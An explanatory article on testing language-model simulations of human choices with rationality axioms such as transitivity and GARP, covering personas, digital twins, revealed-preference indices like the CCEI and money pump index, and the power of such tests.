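# Rationality Axioms as Tests of Language-Model Simulations of Human Behavior

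## What is a language-model simulation of people, and what would make it accurate?

A language-model simulation of people uses a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to answer questions in place of human beings. The model receives a survey question, a laboratory task or a shopping decision, usually with a description of the person it should play, and its output is treated as that person's answer. Social scientists use such simulations to try out questionnaires and experiments before they pay human participants. Companies use them to guess how customers would respond to a new product or price. The simulated answers are cheap and almost immediate, but they may not resemble what people would really say, and a large literature now compares them with results from real surveys and experiments.

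One proposed check of a simulation needs no human answers. Economists describe a rational chooser by a few axioms, such as transitivity, which requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A researcher can search a set of simulated choices for violations of these axioms. How much the researcher can learn from this search about how well the simulation predicts people depends on how the axioms relate to what people do, and on what the simulation is supposed to predict.

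### Building a simulated person

Everything starts from a piece of text, the prompt. Here is an invented one for a budget choice, in which somebody divides a fixed sum between goods at given prices:

> You are a 46-year-old bus driver in Ohio, married, with two children. You have $24 to spend on coffee and fruit this week, and you will spend all of it. A bag of coffee costs $6 and a box of fruit costs $3. How many of each do you buy? Answer with two numbers.

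The model might output "2 bags of coffee, 4 boxes of fruit", which comes to exactly $24. The researcher can change the prices, ask again in a fresh conversation, and repeat this to collect a few dozen shopping baskets from the same imaginary driver.

Without its opening sentence, this would be a bare prompt, a task that doesn't specify who is carrying it out. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, used prompts like this to estimate demand for groceries. They described the model only as a customer, gave it a product on a store shelf and its price, and asked it to fill a blank with "purchase" or "not purchase". Because a language model picks its words partly at random, the same question can get different answers, so they asked it 50 times at each price and took the share of purchases as the probability of buying.

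The opening sentence about the bus driver turns the bare prompt into a demographic persona. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a common approach, in which the researcher lists characteristics such as age, gender and education, describes the situation, and asks how this type of person would respond. Many personas, in the proportions of the census, make up a synthetic population. The method is convenient because it requires no contact with actual bus drivers, but that is also its weakness. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports that models do not keep to their personas consistently, have particular trouble with uncommon preferences, and may fall back on stereotypes.

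A digital twin simulates an individual rather than a type of person. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) defines it as a simulation that is given one person's real responses and has to answer new questions as that person would. Twin-2K-500, a widely used public dataset, shows the usual setup. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes it as containing over two thousand people's answers to 500 questions that researchers may show the model and 88 more that they hold back for testing.

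The prompts are fairly blunt. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) includes one that begins "You are the Digital Twin of a specific human" and instructs the model to treat the person's past answers as evidence about behavior, not as a script. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) puts the profile first, followed by all the held-out questions in a single request. If the software cannot parse the reply, it repeats the request up to ten times.

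Simulations can be built from interviews as well as past survey answers. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an automated voice interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, on subjects from childhood to experiences of arrest. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. Each participant received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, a cost that probably helps explain why demographic personas remain popular.

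### Three targets: the individual, the spread and the effect

A simulation may have to reproduce one individual's answer, the spread of answers in a population, or the effect of a change such as a price rise. Success at one of these does not bring the others with it. Suppose that ten real shoppers consider a bag of coffee. At $6, shoppers 1 to 6 buy it. At $7, only shoppers 1 to 4 do. Three imaginary simulations of the same ten people might come out like this:

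| | Buyers at $6 | Buyers at $7 | Effect of the price rise | Individuals right at $6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real shoppers | 6 (nos. 1–6) | 4 (nos. 1–4) | 2 fewer | – |
| Simulation A | 10 (everyone) | 8 (nos. 1–8) | 2 fewer | 6 of 10 |
| Simulation B | 6 (nos. 5–10) | 6 (nos. 5–10) | none | 2 of 10 |
| Simulation C | 6 (nos. 1–6) | 0 | 6 fewer | 10 of 10 |

A shop that wants to know how many customers it would lose by charging the extra dollar should use Simulation A, even though A wrongly predicts that everyone will buy coffee at $6. Simulation B predicts the correct number of buyers at $6 but misidentifies most of them. Simulation C is completely accurate at the current price but makes errors once the price changes.

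Real simulations fail in similar ways. Simulation A matches six shoppers in ten by giving everybody the most common answer, and that method is hard to beat. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, Park and colleagues found that the most common answer matched 59.3% of individual responses. Demographic personas running on Claude Opus 5.5, a recent Anthropic model, matched 60.4%, only about one percentage point more. Twins built from both the interview and survey answers matched 72.8%. A sensible ceiling is 79.5%, the rate at which participants repeated their own answers two weeks later, because people change their minds or tick a different box on a different day. The twins closed about two thirds of the gap between the demographic personas' accuracy and that ceiling.

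The improvement did not carry over to decisions about money. Park and colleagues also had participants play five economic games with real stakes, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the demographic personas missed the participants' choices by 0.27 on average and the full twins by 0.29. Predicting the group average for everybody would have missed by 0.28. Budget choices look more like these games than like questions about religion or trust in Congress, so a twin's accuracy on an opinion survey is weak evidence that it will spend money the way the person it simulates does.

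In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) scored the same simulations on individual answers and on the overall distribution of answers. They built simulated people from answers that a panel of Dutch households gave before 2023, then tested them on later answers from the same respondents. Adding information about each respondent improved the distribution much more than it improved the individual answers. With no such information, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of individual answers. With a profile of the person and the earlier answers most closely related in meaning to the question, it matched 53.1%. Between the same two conditions, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the simulated and real distributions, which is zero when they are identical, fell from 0.530 to 0.306.

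A simulation may also be right about most individuals but understate how much the population varies, since its errors tend to fall on people with unusual answers. In the study by Park and colleagues, the standard deviation of the demographic personas' answers was only 0.70 times that of the real participants' answers, and the full twins' was still only 0.87 times. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a Pew Research Center report by Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026), found that synthetic respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal.

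Experimenters care most about effects, and language models can often reproduce these. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) tested models on nine published experiments on business decisions, and the models often reproduced the finding. For instance, simulated sellers at an auction set a higher minimum price when there were more bidders, as human sellers do. But the distribution of answers often had the wrong shape, without the extremes and separate clusters of human answers. These were older models, running without the step-by-step reasoning of current ones.

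Newer models still have trouble with effect sizes. Across five social-science experiments, Park and colleagues found that demographic personas overstated the effect by a median factor of 8.2, and the full twins by 4.9. The twins ranked the five effects almost correctly, with a correlation of 0.92 between simulated and real sizes, though five experiments are few. A researcher could use such a simulation to pick the most promising of several experiments, but it would be a poor guide to how many participants to recruit, because overstating an effect fivefold makes the required sample look far too small. Simulations may also produce effects where none exist. Hullman and colleagues cite a comparison with 156 psychology and management studies in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant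 among humans.

The response to a price rise matters because most consistency tests use price changes. Gui and Toubia set eleven prices for each of 40 grocery products, from zero to twice the regular price. Among 991 Americans who answered the same questions, demand fell as the price went up. In the bare-prompt simulation, run on the small and now dated model GPT-4o-mini, demand first rose and then fell, even when Gui and Toubia left out the price of zero.

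Their explanation is that the model uses the price to infer details the prompt leaves out. When they asked it to fill in what the customer had paid last time, or what a rival product cost, its answers rose with the price in the prompt. That inference is reasonable for ordinary sales records, since an expensive carton of juice is usually sold in an expensive shop. But it invalidates a simulated experiment, because a higher price in the prompt also changes the imagined shop, while a human participant stays the same person in the same circumstances whatever price the experimenter shows.

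Adding demographic details improved the simulated demand curve but did not fix it. Stating the competitor's price made it worse in a different way, because simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the competitor and never otherwise, whereas real demand falls gradually as the price rises. Telling the model that the price was drawn at random helped for every model Gui and Toubia tried, but the average error in GPT-4o-mini's purchase probabilities only fell from 0.53 to 0.40, which is still very large for a number between 0 and 1.

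### Testing without human answers

All of these verdicts required a comparison with real people. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, call this external validation and distinguish it from internal validation, which examines the simulation's own consistency. They adopt a standard from the older simulation literature, which is that the output should be accurate enough for its intended purpose over the range of cases it is meant to cover.

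The trouble is that people want simulations most where that range contains no human answers. If a good survey on the question exists, nobody needs the simulated one. Hullman and colleagues list the tempting cases: elites and small minorities who are hard to recruit, people in the past, experiments too unethical to run. Commerce has more everyday examples. *LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing* (2026) uses a simulated population to forecast demand for a pair of H&M trousers at any price the seller might consider, with new products in mind. One can check a simulation on a neighboring question where data exist and hope that the success carries over, but as Hullman and colleagues point out, nothing guarantees that it will. (Statistical calibration, which corrects simulated answers with the help of a human sample, again needs the humans.)

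Internal tests, which check whether choices are consistent with one another, are therefore attractive. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) argues that they are especially valuable where no key of correct choices exists or where one would be too expensive to make. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, explains how to run such a test on budget choices. The researcher gives the model a fixed role, varies prices and income, and computes from the replies alone how far they depart from the axioms. The role stays fixed within each batch because a nurse's choices need not be consistent with a banker's. A model can also work through thousands of problems, while human subjects tire after a few dozen.

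Andrews, however, is writing about language models in general, whose choices one might want to be rational for their own sake. Using the same check on simulated people requires a further premise about the people being simulated. Hullman and colleagues describe several studies that already rely on something like this premise, since they treat agreement with economic theory as a sign of a good simulation.

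Conservation of energy can show that a physics simulation is wrong without any measurements of the real system. A frictionless pendulum released from rest at 30 degrees keeps its total energy constant, so it never swings higher than 30 degrees. If a simulated one reaches 40 degrees, the simulator is wrong. This test can also catch errors that an ordinary accuracy score misses. In *Prediction Is Not Physics*, Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict a pendulum's motion step by step. Its predicted paths were very close to the true ones, with an average squared error of 0.00034, but the energy along them varied 36,000 times as much as it did along the true paths. The multiple is so large partly because the true energy varies only through rounding in the computation. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a simulated pendulum that stayed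 motionless at 30 degrees would also conserve energy.

A simulated shopper who picks coffee over tea, tea over cocoa, and cocoa over coffee violates transitivity, just as the climbing pendulum violates the conservation of energy. Again, we can see the violation without any human data. Physicists can reject the pendulum because no real pendulum behaves like that. Whether we can reject the shopper for the same reason depends on whether real people ever violate the axioms of choice.

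## How do revealed-preference and transitivity tests work?

A transitivity test on coffee, tea and cocoa has three questions: coffee or tea, tea or cocoa, and coffee or cocoa. There are eight possible sets of answers. Six fit a ranking of the drinks, one for each possible ranking, and the other two form a cycle, such as choosing coffee over tea, tea over cocoa, and cocoa over coffee. Someone who answers by tossing a coin will therefore pass 75% of the time. Longer lists are much harder to pass by luck. Five drinks form ten pairs, which allow 1,024 sets of answers, and only 120 of those fit a ranking, so random answers pass about 12% of the time.

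A circular set of choices doesn't always show that the chooser is inconsistent. *GARP for Kids*, an experiment by Harbaugh, Krause and Berry on children's snack choices, defines transitivity with the proviso "barring indifference". A shopper who likes three drinks equally may take any of them on any day, so circular choices among them aren't evidence of inconsistency. Plain pairwise questions can't distinguish indifference from inconsistency, but budget choices often can because every option has a price.

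### Baskets and prices

A shopper has $10 a week to spend on coffee and fruit. In week 1, coffee costs $1 a bag and fruit costs $2 a box, and the shopper buys 2 bags and 4 boxes. In week 2, coffee costs $2 and fruit costs $1, and the shopper buys 4 bags and 2 boxes. Economists write this as buying (2,4) at prices (1,2) and (4,2) at prices (2,1).

| | Cost of the fruit-heavy basket (2,4) | Cost of the coffee-heavy basket (4,2) |
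|---|---|---|
| Week 1, prices (1,2) | **$10, bought** | $8 |
| Week 2, prices (2,1) | $8 | **$10, bought** |

In week 1 the shopper could have bought the coffee-heavy basket and kept $2, but bought the fruit-heavy one. Economists call this a direct revealed preference for the fruit-heavy basket. In general, somebody who buys basket x at prices p directly reveals a preference for x over every basket y that costs no more than x at those prices. In symbols, the condition is p·y ≤ p·x, where p·y is the total cost of y at prices p. If y costs less than x, the revealed preference is strict.

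The leftover $2 rules out indifference. If the two baskets were equally good, the shopper could have bought the cheaper one, spent the $2 on another box of fruit and been better off. This assumes that the shopper always wants a little more of something, which economists call nonsatiation. In week 2 the shopper turned down the fruit-heavy basket, which would also have left $2. So the shopper strictly prefers each basket to the other, which no ranking allows.

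In effect, the shopper bought more of whichever good had become more expensive. A simulated shopper that infers things about the shop from its prices, as Gui and Toubia's did, could easily do the same. It would then look inconsistent, when it had actually assumed a different situation each week.

Economists use three axioms to rule out contradictions of this sort. The weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP), which Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938, covers pairs: somebody who directly reveals a preference for x over a different basket y cannot also directly reveal a preference for y over x. Hendrik Houthakker's strong axiom (SARP) of 1950 extends this rule to chains, in which x is preferred to y, y to z, and so on back to x. The generalized axiom (GARP) also covers chains, but it treats a closed chain as a violation only if at least one preference in it is strict. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability,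 and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (Polisson and Quah, 2024) traces the name to Hal Varian in 1982 and the idea to Sydney Afriat, who called it cyclical consistency in 1967. All three axioms apply to a single chooser with stable preferences; tests for whole populations are based on random utility models instead.

Chains catch shoppers whom WARP lets through. Suppose that somebody spends $6 a week on hot drinks, always buying three of the same kind:

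| | Three coffees | Three teas | Three cocoas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | **$6, bought** | $3 | $9 |
| Week 2 | $9 | **$6, bought** | $3 |
| Week 3 | $3 | $9 | **$6, bought** |

No two weeks' choices contradict each other. In week 1, the shopper chose coffee over cheaper tea. In week 2, the shopper bought tea, but the coffees would have cost $9, which was over budget. Across all three weeks, though, the choices imply that the shopper prefers coffee to tea, tea to cocoa and cocoa to coffee, so SARP and GARP both fail. This pattern is impossible with only two goods. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) note in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* that checking WARP is then equivalent to checking SARP.

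SARP and GARP treat ties differently. If a bag of coffee and a box of fruit each cost $1, a shopper might buy 3 bags and 7 boxes one week, then 6 bags and 4 boxes the next. Both baskets cost $10 in both weeks. SARP treats the two choices as a contradiction, but GARP allows them because a shopper who doesn't care about the mix could choose this way. *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* (Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh, 2013) describes GARP as the axiom that researchers most commonly test.

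### Afriat's theorem

A utility function gives every basket a score, and somebody who maximizes it always picks the highest-scoring basket that the budget allows. Such a person's choices never go round in a circle. Afriat's theorem shows that a finite set of budget choices satisfies GARP if and only if some well-behaved utility function explains all of them. Well-behaved here means continuous, increasing in every good, and concave, which means roughly that extra amounts are worth less and less.

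The theorem can be restated as a set of inequalities. Number the purchases, and write xₜ for the basket that the shopper bought at prices pₜ. Then look for two numbers per purchase, a utility level Uₜ and a positive number λₜ, such that for every pair of purchases s and t

> Uₛ − Uₜ ≤ λₜ × (pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ)

λₜ is the utility an extra dollar would have given the shopper on occasion t, and the bracket is how much more basket s would have cost than the basket actually bought. Switching to basket s cannot raise utility by more than this extra cost multiplied by λₜ. If basket s was cheaper, the right-hand side is negative, so basket s must have been worse.

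For the shopper who bought (2,4) and then (4,2), the inequalities require U₂ − U₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and U₁ − U₂ ≤ −2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which no positive λ₁ and λ₂ can satisfy.

When suitable numbers Uₜ and λₜ exist, they also define a utility function. The utility of any basket x is the smallest of the values Uₜ + λₜ × (pₜ·x − pₜ·xₜ) across all the purchases. The basket the shopper bought on occasion t then has utility Uₜ, and no basket the shopper could afford on that occasion has a higher utility, so every purchase was the best available.

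Choices that pass the test always fit more than one utility function. Crawford and De Rock (2013), in *Empirical Revealed Preference*, point out that if any nonsatiated utility function explains the data, a well-behaved one does too, so no set of budget choices could refute concavity. A pass proves that the choices could have come from maximizing a utility function, but it doesn't identify the function or prove that the chooser maximized one.

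GARP narrows down what a consistent shopper can buy next. Suppose a second shopper faced the same two weeks, buying 5 bags of coffee and 2½ boxes of fruit in week 1, then 2½ bags and 5 boxes in week 2. These choices pass because each basket would have been unaffordable in the other week, at $12.50. In week 3 both goods cost $1 and the shopper has $8 to spend. Either old basket would now cost only $7.50, so the shopper must strictly prefer whatever they buy to both of them. To avoid a contradiction, the new basket must have been unaffordable in both earlier weeks, which leaves the half of the budget line with more than 2 and fewer than 6 bags of coffee. Crawford and De Rock explain how further observations can shrink this range.

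To run the test, a computer tabulates what each basket would have cost on every other occasion, links the baskets into chains, and looks for a chain that returns to its start and includes a strict link. Alternatively, a linear programming package can search directly for the numbers U and λ.

Chen and colleagues ran this kind of test on GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. They told the model that it was a human decision maker who should choose what it liked most, and gave it 100 points to divide between two goods at randomly generated prices. Each batch of 25 such tasks received one score. They collected 100 batches in each of four settings, for a total of 10,000 decisions. In these settings, the model chose between two risky assets, chose between payments now and in a month, divided money between itself and a stranger, or bought meat and tomatoes.

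Prompts that offer a short list of baskets, or require whole-number quantities, need a slightly different test because the shopper may be unable to spend the whole budget. In an experiment by Harbaugh and colleagues, children chose from lists of three to seven combinations of potato chips and fruit juice. The researchers counted a child as strictly preferring x to y only if the child chose x from a list that also included a basket with at least as much of both goods as y and more of at least one.

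### Four ways to score a violation

Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2024), in *Finite Tests from Functional Characterizations*, stress that revealed-preference tests are exact, meaning that they reject a data set if and only if no suitable preference could have produced it. One mistake in 25 decisions may therefore be enough to fail, so researchers usually report an index of how far the choices are from passing.

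Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) ignores small differences in cost. For a fraction e between 0 and 1, choosing x over y counts as a revealed preference only if y would have cost at most e times what the shopper spent. The CCEI is the largest e at which GARP holds. The shopper with the two contradictory baskets chose a $10 basket over an $8 one both times. At e = 0.9, both comparisons still violate GARP because $8 is less than $9. At e = 0.8, the threshold is also $8, so both comparisons become ties and the violation disappears. The CCEI is therefore 0.8.

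The Houtman-Maks index is the share of decisions that remains after the researcher drops as few as possible to satisfy GARP. It does not depend on how much money the violations involve. Here the researcher has to drop one of the two weeks, so the index is one half.

*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, by Echenique, Lee and Shum, bases the money pump index on an imaginary trader who profits from the shopper's inconsistent choices. The trader buys the coffee-heavy basket for $8 at week 1 prices and sells it to the shopper for $10 in week 2. The trader also buys the fruit-heavy basket for $8 at week 2 prices and sells it to the shopper for $10 in week 1. The index is the trader's $4 profit divided by the shopper's total spending of $20, or 0.2. A higher index means a worse violation.

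In *Testing for Rationality with Consumption Data*, Dean and Martin (2011) objected that the Houtman-Maks index counts a $1 slip the same as a $100 slip. They weighted each revealed preference by the difference in cost between the two bundles, and looked for the cheapest set of revealed preferences whose removal breaks every circle. In the two-week example, removing one comparison worth $2 out of the $20 is enough, which gives a score of 0.1. They published a version of this measure as the minimum cost index in *Measuring Rationality with the Minimum Cost of Revealed Preference Violations* (2016). It reflects both the number of violations and their severity.

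Dean and Martin invented two consumers, A and B, to show what the Houtman-Maks index misses. Each spends $10 twice and contradicts himself once. Here they are next to the coffee and fruit shopper:

| | Cost of the two rejected baskets | CCEI | Houtman-Maks | Money pump | Minimum cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee and fruit shopper | $8 and $8 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Consumer A | $8 and $7 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
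| Consumer B | $9 and $8 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The Houtman-Maks index is the same for everyone. The CCEI is the same for the first two because breaking the weakest link in a preference cycle is enough to break the cycle, so the size of the other links doesn't affect the score. The money pump index adds up all the links.

Checking every circle takes a lot of computation. Echenique and colleagues calculate that 26 purchases can form about 4 × 10²⁵ different circles, and Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues, in a comment on *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, showed that the mean and median of the index are computationally hard to find. In practice, researchers take shortcuts. For example, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, average only over circles of two purchases.

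Lanier and Quah (2024) prove in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* that no index can both change smoothly with the data and give a perfect score to exactly those choices that satisfy GARP. In their example, a consumer with $12 buys (4,4) at prices (2,1) and (2,5) at prices (1,2). The second basket would have cost $9 on the first occasion, and the first basket would have cost exactly $12 on the second. These choices violate GARP, but the CCEI is still a perfect 1, because reducing the budget used in the comparisons by any amount, however small, removes the violation. The Houtman-Maks index correctly gives a lower score, 0.5, but it jumps to 1 if the consumer's first basket has very slightly less of the first good and enough more of the second to still cost $12.

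Andrews, who wants to use these indices to evaluate and train language models, proves that such ties have zero probability if the researcher draws the prices at random from a continuous range and the model spends its whole budget. Ties can still occur with round prices and whole-number quantities, which are natural choices in a prompt.

### What a CCEI of 0.8 means

The CCEI is by far the most popular of the four. Many papers interpret a score of 0.8 to mean that a person wasted 20% of their income, and rank people by their scores. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects to both practices.

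Waste implies a goal that the consumer could have reached for less money. He argues that the goal can't be utility, since no utility function is compatible with the choices. Supposing that the consumer wanted those particular baskets doesn't help either. In one of his examples, a consumer with a CCEI of 0.8 spends 2 units of money on two baskets but could have bought both for 1.3 by buying each at the other's prices, which would be a waste of 35% rather than the 20% that the CCEI is taken to indicate.

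He illustrates his objection to ranking people with Alice and Bob, who each choose sometimes as Dr Jekyll and sometimes as Mr Hyde. Hyde spends 10% of the budget on the first of two goods, and Jekyll spends 90%. Alice is Hyde in nine periods out of ten, whereas Bob switches every period. Most of us would call Alice more consistent, but both have a CCEI of 0.8, because one conflict between a Jekyll choice and a Hyde choice is enough to set the score, and repeating the conflict doesn't lower it. The Houtman-Maks index does separate them. Alice scores 0.9, because her choices become consistent once we drop her single Jekyll period, and Bob scores 0.5.

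The CCEI can even move in the wrong direction, rising as Jekyll's and Hyde's choices grow further apart. In another of Echenique's examples, with four goods, the two have almost no purchases in common. As each concentrates spending on a single favorite good, the distance between their budget shares grows from 1 to about 1.4, and the CCEI rises from 0.42 to 0.50. Echenique concedes that this measure of distance is arbitrary, though reasonable.

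A model simulating a person can slip out of character partway through a batch of choices. The CCEI then reflects how severely its choices in character conflict with its choices out of character, and it may be no lower for ten slips than for one.

Polisson and Quah see no difficulty in interpreting the index, and they defend it with a more careful reading. If a consumer has a CCEI of 0.9, then under some well-behaved utility function, the consumer could never have saved more than about 10% of any purchase while staying equally well off. Under every well-behaved utility function, the consumer could have saved about 10% on at least one purchase. Echenique recommends the same wording, so the disagreement is mostly with applied papers that describe the index in terms of waste.

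On this reading, the CCEI reflects a chooser's worst purchase, so measuring how often the chooser is inconsistent requires another index. Echenique advises researchers to report several indices. He also likes the money pump index because it is easy to interpret as an amount of money. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) has since connected the amount a trader can extract to how far the consumer falls short of maximizing utility. The CCEI has no natural pass mark, though Varian once suggested 0.95 for what he called "sentimental reasons".

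### Power

A perfect score means little if the budgets made violations impossible. Suppose the shopper's income rises from $10 to $15 while prices stay the same, and the shopper spends all of it each week. The basket bought with $15 was not affordable with $10, so the two weeks' choices cannot contradict each other. A violation is possible only if the budget lines cross.

Even when budget lines cross, few people may fail the test. In the coffee and fruit example, the lines cross at 3⅓ bags of coffee and 3⅓ boxes of fruit. The shopper fails only by buying less than 3⅓ bags of coffee in week 1, when coffee is cheap, and less than 3⅓ boxes of fruit in week 2, when fruit is cheap. Each of these ranges covers a third of that week's budget line, so someone who picks a random point on each line fails only one time in nine.

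A test's power is usually measured as the probability that random choices would fail it. *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization* (Bronars, 1987) introduced the benchmark, an imaginary chooser who is equally likely to pick any point on each budget line. This chooser is more likely to fail when more of the budget lines cross. Harbaugh and colleagues gave the children 11 budgets and simulated 10,000 random choosers with the same budgets. On average, 8.91 of the 11 random choices were involved in a violation, and the CCEI was 0.648.

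Without such a yardstick, a good score on an index can be misleading. Dean and Martin studied the grocery purchases of 977 households in the Denver area. To make a household's remaining revealed preferences consistent, they had to remove preferences worth an average of only 0.16% of its spending. But if the households had chosen at random from the same budgets, the average would still have been only 0.45%.

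A uniformly random chooser is an easy benchmark to beat, since real people don't spread their purchases evenly along a budget line. Andreoni and colleagues discuss an alternative, the bootstrap, which draws each simulated chooser's basket from what participants bought on that budget. The children's budgets were still a demanding test under a version of this benchmark. The simulated choosers averaged 8.29 violations, compared with 8.91 under uniformly random choice, and only 2% had none.

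Andreoni and colleagues also point out that a small inconsistency is enough to produce a violation if people tend to choose near the points where budget lines cross. The design is then efficient even when it detects few violators.

Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, use a statistical test that starts by assuming the consumer behaves randomly and accepts approximate utility maximization only if the data reject that assumption.

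A test that is good at detecting random choice can miss other kinds of inconsistency. Echenique constructs two pairs of budgets that are equally demanding for a random chooser, because one pair is the other with the goods relabeled. A consumer who follows Hyde's preferences on the first budget and Jekyll's on the second scores about 0.2 on one pair but commits no violations on the other. A researcher who worries that a model will drift between characters should therefore simulate a drifting chooser when picking the budgets.

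### Rules that always pass

Some choice rules satisfy GARP, and so score a CCEI of 1, on any set of budgets, however many there are and however they cross. One such rule is to spend half the money on each good. With m dollars and prices p₁ and p₂, it buys m/(2p₁) of the first good and m/(2p₂) of the second. Of all the baskets the shopper can afford, this one has the largest product of the two quantities. If the shopper spends a on the first good and b on the second, that product is ab/(p₁p₂), and two amounts that add up to m have the largest product when they are equal. The rule therefore maximizes a utility function, so its choices always satisfy GARP. The second shopper, who bought 5 bags and 2½ boxes and then 2½ bags and 5 boxes, was following this rule.

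Any other fixed split passes too. So does spending everything on coffee, or everything on whichever good is cheaper.

Harbaugh and colleagues first tried their experiment on economics graduate students and faculty, hoping to use them as a benchmark for the children. Most of these participants spent all their money on a single good. They said afterwards that they knew this would satisfy GARP, and that they cared more about avoiding an embarrassing violation than about getting the snacks they liked. The researchers replaced them with undergraduates who had not yet learned the theory.

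A language model doesn't receive the snacks it chooses, and splitting the budget equally between two goods is one of the easiest rules it could follow. If it always did this, it would choose identical baskets when simulating the bus driver from Ohio, a nurse and a banker, and all three would get perfect consistency scores.

Choices under risk allow stricter tests. Independence, a von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom, requires that mixing two gambles with the same third prospect not reverse their order. For example, someone who prefers a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $45 must also prefer a 25% chance of $30 to a 20% chance of $45. Together with transitivity and two more technical axioms, independence leads to expected utility, which weights the utility of each outcome by its known probability. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2014), in *Asset Demand Based Tests of Expected Utility Maximization*, derive what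 this implies for budget choices. When the probabilities are not stated, subjective expected utility requires that one set of beliefs and one utility function together explain all the choices. Polisson, Quah and Renou (2017), in *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty*, provide a general method that also covers several rival theories.

Some mechanical rules violate these axioms. Suppose an investor divides money between two accounts, and a fair coin decides which one pays out. Always putting everything into the first account satisfies GARP, but it violates expected utility when the second account offers a better rate. An investor who always splits the money in half satisfies both.

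## Whose choices have to be consistent: one person's, a persona's or a population's?

GARP and transitivity restrict the choices of a single decision-maker. Two people can rank coffee and tea differently without either being irrational. When Harbaugh and colleagues tested children, each set of 11 choices came from one child, but a language model's answers aren't grouped by decision-maker. A hundred answers to one prompt could represent one indecisive person, a hundred different people, or something in between, and the researcher has to decide which before picking a test.

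### Setting up a single chooser

If the researcher asks every question in one conversation, the model can see its earlier answers and stick to them, which it can't do in separate calls. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested Meta's Llama models on pairs of gambles in separate calls, so that no choice could influence another. Separate calls are the harder test for a simulated person, because the model may fill in gaps in the prompt differently from one call to the next. If the prompt doesn't mention whether the bus driver likes coffee, for example, he may like it in one call and dislike it in another.

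The researcher also sets the temperature, which controls how random the output is. Before each word, the model computes a score for every word that could come next. If "coffee" has score c and "tea" has score t, then at temperature τ the model picks coffee over tea with probability

> e^(c/τ) / (e^(c/τ) + e^(t/τ))

If c is one point higher than t, the model answers "coffee" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. At zero it always answers "coffee". Buchanan and Foster (2026) show in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that this rule is mathematically the same as adding random noise to each score, scaled by the temperature, and picking the highest total.

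Removing the noise doesn't guarantee consistency. The scores within one prompt always rank the options, but a transitivity test needs three prompts, and the score for coffee can change from one to the next. Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios in separate two-item menus, and found almost perfect transitivity. But moving a portfolio to a different position in the menu, or adding a third that was plainly worse, changed how strongly the models preferred one to another. Zero temperature hides such changes unless they reverse the choice, because preferences of 51% and 99% both become 100%.

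Andrews's advice to keep the role fixed within each batch of questions suits a digital twin, which stands for one individual. He would also count violations that arise because the researcher worded the same problem in two ways, although people's answers can depend on wording too. A demographic persona is less clear-cut. Many people may fit a description such as "married 46-year-old bus driver in Ohio", and some like coffee while others don't. A model that answers "coffee" in 60% of calls may be representing this group accurately, in which case its answers to the fixed prompt represent many people rather than one.

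### A rational population with circular preferences

Suppose that a population consists of three equal groups, each with its own ranking of the drinks:

| Ranking | Coffee or tea? | Tea or cocoa? | Cocoa or coffee? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, tea, cocoa | Coffee | Tea | Coffee |
| Tea, cocoa, coffee | Tea | Tea | Cocoa |
| Cocoa, coffee, tea | Coffee | Cocoa | Cocoa |
| **Majority (two thirds)** | **Coffee** | **Tea** | **Cocoa** |

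A majority can prefer coffee to tea, tea to cocoa, and cocoa to coffee even when each person's preferences are transitive. The Marquis de Condorcet formalized this voting paradox in 1785. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) traces the idea to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses the paradox to illustrate why averaging people's preferences cannot explain how a group behaves.

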